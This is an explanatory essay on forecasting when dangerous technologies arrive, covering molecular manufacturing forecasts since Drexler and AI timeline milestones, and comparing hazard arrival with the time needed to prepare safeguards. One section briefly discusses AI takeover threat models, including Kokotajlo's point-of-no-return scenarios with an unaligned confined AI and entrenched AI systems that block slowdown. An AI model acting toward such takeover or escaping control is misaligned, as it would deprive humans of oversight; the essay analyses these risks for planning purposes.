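# How far off dangerous nanotechnology and AI are, and whether there is time to prepare

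## What does it mean to say that a dangerous technology is years away?

In discussions of dangerous technology, a timeline is a forecast of when a specified capability will arrive. Such forecasts have been central to the debates over molecular manufacturing and advanced artificial intelligence. Molecular manufacturing, which does not yet exist, would use nanoscale machines to build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work, and the dispute is about how soon they will do enough of it to be dangerous. In both debates the worry is a hazardous capability, meaning one that could cause catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of control.

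Safeguards also take time, because researchers have to invent them, companies have to build them in, and governments may have to legislate or negotiate. A safety measure's preparation time runs from the start of work until the measure is in use. An estimated date for the hazard means little unless it is compared with this preparation time.

### Molecular manufacturing

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described assemblers, programmable molecular machines that build structures, possibly including copies of themselves. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes from an interview by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes his later, more specific proposal for a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop machine or larger. It would take in cheap, simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen,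 nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of nanoscale devices would bring these molecules together at chosen places and times, in a set order, so that they bond into small blocks with every atom in its intended position. Larger machinery would then join the blocks into the product specified by a data file. With parts 1 nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres a second, a single device could perform about 100 million reactions a second. Drexler now prefers the name atomically precise manufacturing, which means roughly the same thing.

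The danger comes from how quickly nanotechnology could build things, including more of its own machinery. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* describes production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short review published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in June 2015, concludes that such factories would make new weapons easier to develop and would let a very small industrial base produce them cheaply in quantity. Its examples are drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. The better-known fear is "grey goo", in which tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told GiveWell that this could not happen by accident and that other risks would come first.

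Very little of what people now call nanotechnology has to do with molecular manufacturing, the potentially dangerous kind. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines the field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This includes carbon nanotubes, shapes folded from DNA and microscopes that image single atoms, none of which is programmable manufacturing of large objects. GiveWell knew of no argument that these other forms of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe. It also found that the 2015 US budget gave the Initiative more than $1.5 billion, while no focused programme was working towards molecular manufacturing. Spending on nanotechnology is therefore poor evidence of how near the dangerous kind is. Scientists disagree about whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, so a forecast has to include some probability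 that it will never be developed.

### The milestones in AI forecasts

Older forecasts of AI usually gave a date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term no longer refers to a single event. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers given the same definition can disagree about whether AGI already exists, as well as about when it will arrive.

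Forecasters have turned to narrower milestones. Several come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The group sets them out in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and gives plainer versions in two later posts, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Two more come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

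| Milestone | When it is reached | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
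| Artificial superintelligence | AI leads the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

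The superhuman AI researcher gets special attention because it could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The later milestones could follow quickly. The main safety problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Solving it before recursive self-improvement starts would mean solving it before the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

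Laboratories cannot measure any of these milestones directly. The nearest measured quantity is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes estimates of it. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

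### "Only years" and "still years"

"Years away" can mean that a hazard will arrive in only a few years, or that there are still years to deal with it. People have drawn opposite conclusions about preparation from these two readings.

The first reading is an argument for haste. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, having concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. GiveWell's 2015 review is an example of the second. GiveWell wrote that molecular manufacturing "does not yet pose a significant risk". It suggested, as one option, that a philanthropist could monitor progress and fund policy research as advanced capabilities came nearer, and added that such research might be better left until experts agreed more about feasibility and dates. The people its staff interviewed thought a sudden jump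 in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it came from a secret crash programme.

Waiting and watching is a sound policy if the warning comes early enough to prepare the safeguard. It was unknown whether it would. The version of the review on Open Philanthropy's website lists as an open question how confident anyone can be of a substantial lead time between early signs of feasibility and deployment.

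Some press coverage at the turn of 2026 also took the second reading. The AI Futures Project had published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in 2027, and in December it moved its forecasts several years later. eWeek gave its article the reassuring headline *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delayed "doom timeline", with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. It also quoted Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who rejected the group's dates but said that capabilities were advancing much faster than safety measures. On his account, the extra years help only if safety work catches up during them.

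The single dates also left out most of the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had published a forecast that gave his main coding milestone a 10% chance of being reached by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A reader who remembered only "the early 2030s" would have missed the 10% chance that it would arrive within about eighteen months and the 10% chance that it would take sixty years or more.

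Forecasts also have conditions, which are just as easy to leave out, and a date that is right under those conditions can mislead someone who plans under different ones. Drexler said in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, but that a well-organised and properly focused research effort might produce them in that time. The 2027 forecast of Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to estimate when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

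### Years until what?

A forecast also needs an event. At least four are in use, and they can lie far apart.

- The first laboratory demonstration. IBM researchers have used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell out their company's name in single atoms on a surface. That showed that people can place atoms one at a time, and it endangered nobody.
- The hazardous capability itself, such as a nanofactory that can turn out weapons, or an AI system that can take over AI research. It may exist inside one organisation before outsiders know of it.
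- An effect in the world, such as mass unemployment or an attack. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay complete social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article.
- The point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

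Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return could pass years before anything visible happens. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers are about to build their own, too soon for anyone to persuade them of the danger. In another, AI systems of modest ability have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends looking at the "time of action", when people can still do something, rather than the time of the event.

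The point of no return is the most relevant date for anyone planning safeguards, and also the hardest to pin down. The LessWrong discussion *AI timelines and points of no return* considers a "soft" version, in which people could still switch the systems off but the geopolitical will to do so has gone. One participant objects that will fluctuates and may return, in which case the point was not one of no return. The date also depends on the remedy. A software fix that takes a month can still help long after it is too late to begin a ten-year treaty negotiation.

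Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, surveys one month's forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and adds more events to the list, including the point when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, a takeover that everyone can see, and human extinction. He notes that people who discuss timelines are talking about different things, and that the careful ones are precise about which. If one forecaster says 2028 and means an AI that does research inside a single company, and another says 2045 and means an economy that runs without human labour, they may not disagree at all.

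A forecast can shift by decades depending on which event people are asked about. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ by about 70 years. They suggest that respondents may have counted physical work under occupations but not under tasks, or may have pictured employers adopting the machines although the question was about feasibility. The gap remains in a newer round, answered in December 2024, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives 2042 and 2098.

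Smaller differences in what is being forecast also affect the estimate. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. The form of the question matters even when the target is the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others for its probability by fixed years. The first group put it 17 years away and the second 34.

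People can still disagree when they are asked about the same event. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected an AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, and much less about how that growth would affect jobs. The staff may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but their stake in the company's success may also bias their forecasts.

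### Comparing arrival time with preparation time

Once the event is defined, whether there is time to prepare depends on whether a safeguard will be ready before the hazard arrives. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the hazard arrives within *t* years from now. If work on the safeguard starts after *s* years and takes *D* years, the safeguard will be ready *s* + *D* years from now, and the probability that it comes too late is *F*(*s* + *D*).

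Suppose preparation takes 6 years, and the hazard has a 25% chance of arriving within 6 years and a 40% chance within 9, with a median arrival date 12 years away. If preparation starts now, there is a 25% chance that it will finish too late. If it starts in 3 years, it will finish in year 9, and the chance of being late rises by 15 percentage points to 40%. A planner who looked only at the median would subtract 6 years of work from 12, find 6 years to spare, and see no harm in waiting for 3 of them.

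With the same invented numbers, two complications raise the chance of being late even if preparation starts today. If preparation is equally likely to take 6 or 9 years, regardless of when the hazard arrives, the chance is halfway between 25% and 40%, or 32.5%. If preparation takes 6 years but the point of no return comes 3 years before the hazard appears, preparation finishes in time only if the hazard is more than 9 years away, so the chance of being late is 40%.

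Someone who finds these chances too high can try to prepare earlier or to delay the hazard. Design-ahead moves some of the work earlier by designing systems, including safeguards, before the tools to build them exist. Pacing delays the hazard by deliberately slowing AI development, or in the extreme case pausing it, so that safety work can keep up.

Cryptographers already plan this way. Quantum computers, if engineers can build them large enough, will break the public-key encryption in use today. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that replacing it would be "neither easy nor fast" and that the replacement has to be finished before the machines exist. The deadline is earlier for information that must stay secret for a long time, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Capgemini's *Becoming quantum-safe*, on the consultancy's website,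 points out that those who delay may still finish in time by rushing the migration, but that rushing carries its own risks.

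## Why was dangerous nanotechnology expected within decades, and why did it not come?

Planning of that kind starts from a forecast of the hazard, in this case molecular manufacturing. In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within ten to fifty years. In 2005 the co-founder of a small think tank thought molecular manufacturing was almost certain by 2020, but it still does not exist. Some steps in the case for expecting it have held up much better than others.

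### From living cells to assemblers

Drexler's argument in *Engines of Creation* began with living cells. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order a strand of RNA specifies. Programmable machines that build molecules are therefore possible. They can even assemble themselves. Biologists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty protein and RNA molecules, combined the parts in test tubes and got working ribosomes back.

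Cells also show that neither heat nor quantum uncertainty rules out all molecular machines, since life depends on such machines. They can work accurately even though heat constantly shakes them. The DNA-copying machinery in some cells, which proofreads its copies, makes less than one error in 100 billion operations.

The next step was for engineers to make molecular machines of their own. In the mid-1980s they could already make DNA with a chosen sequence and put it into bacteria, which would produce the matching protein. But they did not know how to design a chain of amino acids that would fold into the shape they wanted. Biochemists could not predict the shapes that long natural proteins fold into, and some despaired of designing new proteins soon. Drexler thought they were confusing prediction with design. Natural proteins did not evolve to fold predictably, but engineers can choose chains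 that do.

Protein is a poor material for machinery because it fails when it gets too dry, too cold or too hot. Drexler wanted protein machines mainly to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials. A programmable protein machine would hold a workpiece and place a small molecule against a chosen spot, where the two would bond. By repeating this, it would build a solid object with every atom in its intended place. Some of the second-generation machines would be assemblers, which could work in acid or a vacuum, use almost any reactive molecule as a tool, and build more assemblers.

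The argument from biology is weaker for the second generation of assemblers. Ribosomes make chains, in water, from a small set of parts, and Drexler acknowledged that no cell makes diamond fibre. He explained that evolution works by small changes, so life could never shut down its protein system and replace it with a better one. That is a good reason not to count the assemblers' absence from nature against them, but it is not evidence that they can be built. Drexler had to rely on chemistry and calculation, without a working example.

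Proteins were one of several possible routes to nanotechnology. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested using large machines to build smaller ones, which would build smaller ones still, until the machines could handle atoms. Drexler's notes add the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers had reported in 1982. It can hold a sharp needle near a surface to within a fraction of an atom's diameter, so it might replace protein machinery for positioning molecular tools.

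Having several routes makes success more likely, but the gain is smaller if the routes share a step that might fail. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. If all three depend on the same final step, and that step has a 50% chance of being possible, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 50%. Every route to the assembler had the same final step, which was to make a machine that builds complex solids by guiding one chemical reaction after another, and nobody had built such a machine.

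Drexler expected competition to drive the work. Each step would bring the next within reach and offer immediate rewards, such as new drugs, enzymes, materials and computers. Aerospace companies would want diamond fibre by the ton, and armed forces would want whatever their rivals might get. Japanese electronics firms and the US Naval Research Laboratory were already working on molecular computing. If one country stopped, others would take the lead. He concluded that the emergence of assemblers was "almost inevitable" unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls prevented it.

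### What Drexler said about dates

Drexler gives the range of ten to fifty years in his answer to an imagined reader who asks why people should not wait and see. Counted from 1986, it runs from 1996 to 2036. He offers no calculation for it there. His answer depended on assemblers arriving within the lifetimes of his readers or their families, and any date in the range would meet that condition. Later in the book he writes that replicating assemblers and thinking machines seem likely to surpass living things "within a few decades".

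He also explains why such dates deserve little trust. Engineers knew that a space shuttle was possible, but their estimates were off by years for its first launch and by billions of dollars for its cost. Feynman saw in 1959 that tiny machines could direct chemical synthesis, but not when this would happen or what it would cost. Biochemists then learned to synthesise DNA without such machines, using chemical tricks that nobody could have foreseen. Drexler argues that we can predict what technology will eventually be able to do, because the laws of nature fix its limits, but not how quickly it will get there.

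One of Drexler's own examples supports this. In 1981 a NASA scientist said on American radio that engineers would be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years, or by 2001. Drexler agreed that such robots were possible and thought only their date was in doubt.

The first milestones came quickly. In 1988 William DeGrado and his colleagues at the chemical company DuPont designed a protein from scratch, a skill the protein route to nanotechnology had lacked. In a 1990 afterword, Drexler wrote that progress had been faster than his book might suggest. He added that a scanning tunnelling microscope, or the related atomic force microscope, might within a few years provide the positioning mechanism for a crude forerunner of the assembler. IBM's researchers learned to arrange atoms on a surface with such a microscope, but no assembler followed.

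### Why there would be little warning at the end

Drexler expected it to become steadily more obvious that assemblers were coming, and he thought the prospect would eventually seize public attention. But he worried that large-scale use might follow the first working assembler within days.

One reason was design-ahead, the practice of designing things before anyone can build them. Some chip companies had already designed microprocessors that no factory could yet make. Once assemblers were imminent and had a well-funded programme behind them, companies and governments would know roughly what they could build and would have software for simulating molecules. In the book's notes, Drexler explains that designers would first settle what a standard assembler will be able to do, then compile a library of machines it could build, with procedures for building them. The first, crude assembler would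 build a standard one, perhaps after some intermediate tools, and the standard one could build anything in the library, turning years of quiet design work into hardware almost at once.

A government with assemblers could program them to copy its existing weapons in better materials, or to make new ones its engineers had designed in advance, and replication would let it produce them in large numbers. Drexler observed that a country could fall several years behind in ordinary military technology and still keep a rough balance with its rivals, but he thought that with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. He also expected computers that do engineering design to bring the first assembler sooner and to make the jump that followed it larger.

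Assemblers could arrive suddenly even after years of public warning. This makes preparation difficult, because nobody can test a safeguard on an assembler until one exists. Drexler thought that the most important defences would need assemblers, and that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it.

### How one machine becomes 69 billion

The claim that assemblers could become abundant in days depends on how fast they copy themselves, which Drexler estimated by counting atoms. An assembler with a working arm might contain a million atoms. A complete replicator would also need several more arms, a reader for its instruction tape, equipment to process chemicals and a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms. The total would be less than 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to leave a wide margin. Working at a million atoms a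 second, such a machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

The figure of a million atoms a second came from a comparison with enzymes. A fast one, such as carbonic anhydrase, can process almost a million molecules a second, and Drexler mentions in his notes that another, catalase, can break down 40 million. He also argued that because an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be slow for it.

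Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is time for 36 rounds of copying. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them. If every copy also makes copies, the total doubles in each round, and after 36 rounds it is

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736,

or nearly 69 billion machines. They would still be easy to overlook. If all their atoms were carbon, the whole collection would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. But 30 more doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring it to more than a tonne. Drexler continues the sum until the machines outweigh the Earth, in less than two days, and remarks that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before.

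A small change in the copying time greatly changes the result after ten hours but has much less effect on the time needed to reach a tonne. The figures below are for the same billion-atom machine.

| Time to make one copy | Machines after ten hours | Time to exceed one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 68.7 billion | About 18 hours |
| 2,000 seconds | 262,144 | About 37 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 8 | About 7.6 days |

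A machine ten times slower than Drexler's would therefore delay large-scale production by about a week. Occasional failures also make little difference. If one copy in ten never works, the population grows by a factor of 1.9 in each round and still reaches about 11 billion machines after ten hours.

Supplies matter much more. In the calculation, every machine always has the materials and energy it needs. Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals that supply both, and growth stops when they run out. Outside the bottle, a replicator would have to find its own fuel and break down whatever it came across, which requires equipment that a machine in the bottle does not need.

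The replication calculation leaves out heat. Drexler discusses heat for a different case, a sheet of assemblers that builds a solid slab. If the slab grew a metre thicker in a day, the waste heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks at once and might ruin the machinery. A rough estimate shows that replicators would have the same problem. Suppose each atom releases one electronvolt when placed, a fraction of the energy of a typical chemical bond. A tonne of machines, each placing a million atoms a second, would then give off about 8 megawatts, enough to boil away about three kilograms of water a second. A few milligrams of replicators in a bottle could shed their heat easily, but tonnes of them would need industrial cooling or would have to work more slowly.

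Drexler later changed his main worry and then his design. In the 1990 afterword he compared a replicator to a car, which needs petrol, oil and brake fluid and could not by accident start to live on tree sap. He now wrote that the enormous problem was abuse. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, said there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. He expected a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less, so if the product can be another factory, the number of factories can still double in about that time.

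### The forecasts of 2003 to 2006

By the early 2000s some of Drexler's readers had narrowed his range. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that studied the social effects of molecular manufacturing. In 2003 Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing within three decades and possibly within ten years. He also published a design for a simple nanofactory that year, and argued that a nanofactory could follow soon after the first device able to build molecular parts.

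Treder (2005), in *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, was bolder, writing that general-purpose molecular manufacturing might be a reality by 2010, likely would be by 2015 and almost certainly would be by 2020. He argued that several techniques could already make complex structures less than 20 atoms wide, and that others for placing single atoms were on the way. Methods that carve small things out of larger ones were converging with methods that build them up from molecules. Factories had used automated assembly for decades, and 3D printers were spreading from industry into homes. He expected economic and military incentives to drive fast development programmes, some of them secret.

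None of this shows how far off a nanofactory is. A technique that makes a structure 20 atoms wide may not be able to make one that moves, make a million of them, or join them into a machine. Home 3D printing shows that a computer file can control a manufacturing process, which nobody doubted. The incentives were real, but they do not show how many problems were unsolved. Treder's forecast depended on several lines of research coming together on schedule, and he did not estimate how long any of them would take.

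His Center had listed thirty studies, on subjects from basic theory to policy, and because he expected the technology soon, he wanted them all to start at once and run in parallel. Most of the programme would have made as much sense if the technology had been thirty years away, but it would have been less urgent.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technological forecasts, was also optimistic. In his endorsement of Drexler's anniversary edition, he saw a clear roadmap "over the next couple of decades" to cheap manufacturing of large objects from the nanoscale up. Drexler gave no date in his letter to readers, but said such abilities might arrive sooner than most people would expect.

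### Smalley's objection

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 Scientific American article, he argued that assemblers were chemically impossible for two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first was that each atom in a chemical reaction interacts with all its neighbours, so a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control the reaction fully. The reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, which has no room for enough fingers because they are made of atoms too. The second was that the fingers would tend to bond with the atom they were carrying and could not always release it in the right place.

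Drexler replied in open letters, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with Smalley's answers in December 2003. He said that he had never proposed such fingers, that enzymes and ribosomes work without them, and that his machines would likewise bring reactive molecules together and let them bond. His 1986 book largely supports him, since it describes this process with enzymes as the model. But some of its sentences encourage the picture Smalley attacked, such as one that describes machines "able to grasp and position individual atoms".

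Smalley then argued that the comparison with enzymes counted against Drexler, because enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water can make the kinds of materials found in living bodies but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would work without a solvent and would use mechanical positioning to do what water and random motion do in a cell. Smalley disagreed, saying that simply pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the desired reaction, because the surrounding atoms also have to move in the right way.

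Apart from the argument about fingers, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether a rigid tool in a vacuum can guide a wide enough range of reactions, reliably enough, to build complex solids. Biology can't settle this, because cells don't build things that way. The microscope experiments of the time couldn't settle it either. IBM's researchers had dragged xenon atoms into place, but those atoms cling only weakly to a surface, and moving them is much easier than making a chosen chemical bond. In 2003 neither man could point to an experiment that decided the matter.

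Drexler later described his exchange with Smalley as a turning point. By his account, it was clear afterward that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press, and young researchers felt freer to talk about ambitious aims. Smalley, who died in 2005, never conceded the point.

### The official reviews

Two official reports addressed the subject within three years of the debate. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and they thought the prospect too distant to concern regulators. On safety, they focused mostly on the possible toxicity of nanoparticles.

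Treder's answer to this sort of judgement was to compare people who discuss only the toxicity of nanoparticles to a driver at night who uses only dipped headlights and so cannot see a chasm further on. Drexler could say that he no longer proposed self-replicating nanorobots, and he had published detailed calculations for desktop factories in *Nanosystems* in 1992. As advice on timing, however, the academies' judgement has held up, since regulators still have no such machines to regulate more than twenty years later.

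The US Congress told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The Council's committee also examined molecular manufacturing, questioning experts and reviewing the analysis in *Nanosystems*. Drexler quotes the committee's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, as saying that the error rates, speed and energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee favoured funding experiments that would connect the theory with something measurable.

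Drexler welcomed this as the first competent judgement in twenty years, but it was neither a refutation nor an endorsement. It also undermines any precise forecast, including Treder's, because if experts cannot say what error rate a nanofactory would achieve, they cannot say how much work it would take to reach an acceptable one.

### Which forecasts have failed

| Made in | Forecast | Latest date it allows | Position in late 2026 |
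|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | NASA scientist: self-replicating robots within twenty years | 2001 | Failed |
| 1986 | Drexler: assemblers within ten to fifty years | 2036 | Open |
| 2003 | Phoenix: within three decades, possibly ten years | 2033 | Open, though the early possibility did not come about |
| 2005 | Treder: likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 | 2020 | Failed |
| 2006 | Kurzweil: within a couple of decades | About 2026 | Unfulfilled, with its time about up |

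The forecasts that have not yet been proved wrong have lasted because they covered a wide range of dates. Drexler's forty-year range has ten years left, and an assembler built in 2035 would prove him right, though his forecast would have been no use to anyone who had prepared for 1996. Treder took more risk. He said the technology "might" exist by 2010, which could hardly be wrong, and that it was likely by 2015, which left room for it not to happen. But he was also wrong when he called it almost certain, and forecasts made with that much confidence should very rarely fail.

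### Explanations for the missed dates

Molecular manufacturing may be physically impossible, at least in the general form that Drexler described. Nobody has demonstrated it, and Smalley's doubts about controlling reactions remain a serious reason for scepticism. The missed dates add to the case, but how much depends on how hard people tried to build an assembler. Suppose an observer in 1986 thought assemblers were equally likely to be possible or impossible. If a determined effort would have had a 50% chance of producing them by now, its failure should raise the observer's probability that they are impossible from 50% to about 67%. If there was so little effort that the chance was only 10%, that probability should rise to only about 53%.

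According to Drexler's 2006 letter, researchers in the United States who worked on small particles, thin coatings and transistors found that calling their work "nanotechnology" multiplied interest in it. Meanwhile, films and science fiction had spread the fear of grey goo. The researchers could not deliver the miracles that the public now associated with the word, and did not want to be blamed for the scare, so they dismissed the idea of molecular manufacturing as nonsense. When the National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001, with billions of dollars to spend, its founders invited no speaker on molecular manufacturing and gave the subject no money.

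Drexler was an injured party, so his account of other people's motives needs caution, but GiveWell supported his main factual claim when it also found in 2015 that no focused programme was working towards molecular manufacturing. Still, a decision made in 2001 cannot explain the fifteen years before it, and it explains little about the rest of the world. Drexler himself says that Europe and Asia had nanotechnology programmes at a similar level, and in 1990 he had reported that Japan was treating the engineering of molecular systems as a basis for the next century's technology. He had originally argued that when one country holds back, another takes the lead, but no country did so when the United States held back.

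Competition was evidently a weaker force than Drexler had supposed. He expected each step to pay for itself, and many did, but a company that can sell a better enzyme, drug or coating has good reason to make more of them and little reason to go on to the next stage of a project that may take decades. In another chapter he remarks that scientists planning their next experiment, and engineers designing their next device, may well ignore everything beyond the first step. He meant this to explain why so few people had studied assemblers, but it explains equally well why so few tried to build them.

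The engineering was probably also harder than the early successes suggested. DeGrado's protein came two years after the book, so anyone who judged the whole route by its first stage would have expected the rest to follow quickly. But a protein that folds as designed is still far from a protein machine that takes instructions, which is itself far from a machine that builds in diamond. Each stage needs the parts from the one before to work together reliably.

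It is difficult to tell how much of the delay came from poor funding and how much from hard engineering, because sponsors avoid projects that look hard, and those projects stay hard without sponsors. Together, the two explain the missed dates without assuming that a law of nature prevents the technology, although they do not rule out such a law. The state of the field in 2006 fits this explanation. By then, researchers could design and make a new protein in weeks, and in a single working day they could make DNA structures of a million atoms that folded as planned. These were large advances since 1986, but Drexler was still urging someone to combine them.

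## How far off is molecular manufacturing now, and could AI bring it forward?

The most careful estimates made since 2010 put molecular manufacturing decades or centuries away, if it is possible at all. Most assume that humans will keep doing the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, molecular manufacturing could arrive far sooner.

### Estimates since 2013

The economist Robin Hanson (2013), in *My Critique Of Drexler*, agreed that physical law allows molecular manufacturing and objected to the idea that it would come soon or suddenly. He guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* the field had covered about 10 to 30% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. If a fraction *p* of the work took 27 years and the pace stays constant, the rest will take

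27 × (1 − *p*) / *p* years.

That gives 63 years if 30% of the work was done and 243 years if 10% was. Hanson rounded this to one to three centuries.

The result depends heavily on a percentage that nobody can measure, because nobody knows all the steps on the way. If the true figure is 5%, the formula gives 513 years, and if it is 50%, only 27. The result depends just as much on the assumption that progress continues at a constant pace. If progress doubled in speed every 20 years, the 63 years would shrink to about 33 and the 243 to about 65. One of Hanson's readers accepted the estimate for human researchers, but thought faster progress would be quite reasonable to expect with sophisticated machine intelligence.

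Hanson's objection to a sudden arrival doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He complained that Drexler had argued carefully that the technology was possible, but that the only reason he gave to expect it suddenly was that the finished technology would work fast. Hanson pointed out that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but that this hardly meant the first nation with any industry could conquer it.

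Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation relied mainly on conversations with five people who knew the subject. Phoenix shared Drexler's view that a dangerous form of molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone all thought it was further away. The decade has passed without that investment or agreement, so the forecast remains untested. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. He blamed the slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, whereas Drexler blamed the lack of consensus about feasibility and methods.

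In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, estimated the prospects for a slightly wider category than molecular manufacturing, which included any nanoscale machinery that could make a broad range of products as cheaply and quickly as a nanofactory. After the equivalent of about nine months' full-time thought, he gave a 20 to 70% chance that such a technology is possible in principle. If it is possible, his median estimate for its arrival was around 2110.

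For the nearer future, he separated two cases according to whether transformative AI comes first, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave a 1 to 2% chance that the technology would arrive by 2040 without such AI coming before it. For the other case he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is possible
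- a 40% chance that, if both of those hold, it follows by 2040.

The product is about 3%, which brings his total for 2040 to between 4 and 5%. He described these figures as unstable and very rough. Much of that total came from AI, although he thought transformative AI by 2040 was unlikely.

Snodin also guessed that the field had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so he must have expected progress to speed up considerably to reach his median of 2110. He said this date depended strongly on when transformative AI arrived.

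### What laboratories can do now

Researchers are following two main routes. The soft route uses proteins and DNA that assemble themselves in water. The hard route uses scanning probe microscopes to put atoms in chosen positions. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured the soft route in 2015, and Moriarty was keener on the hard one.

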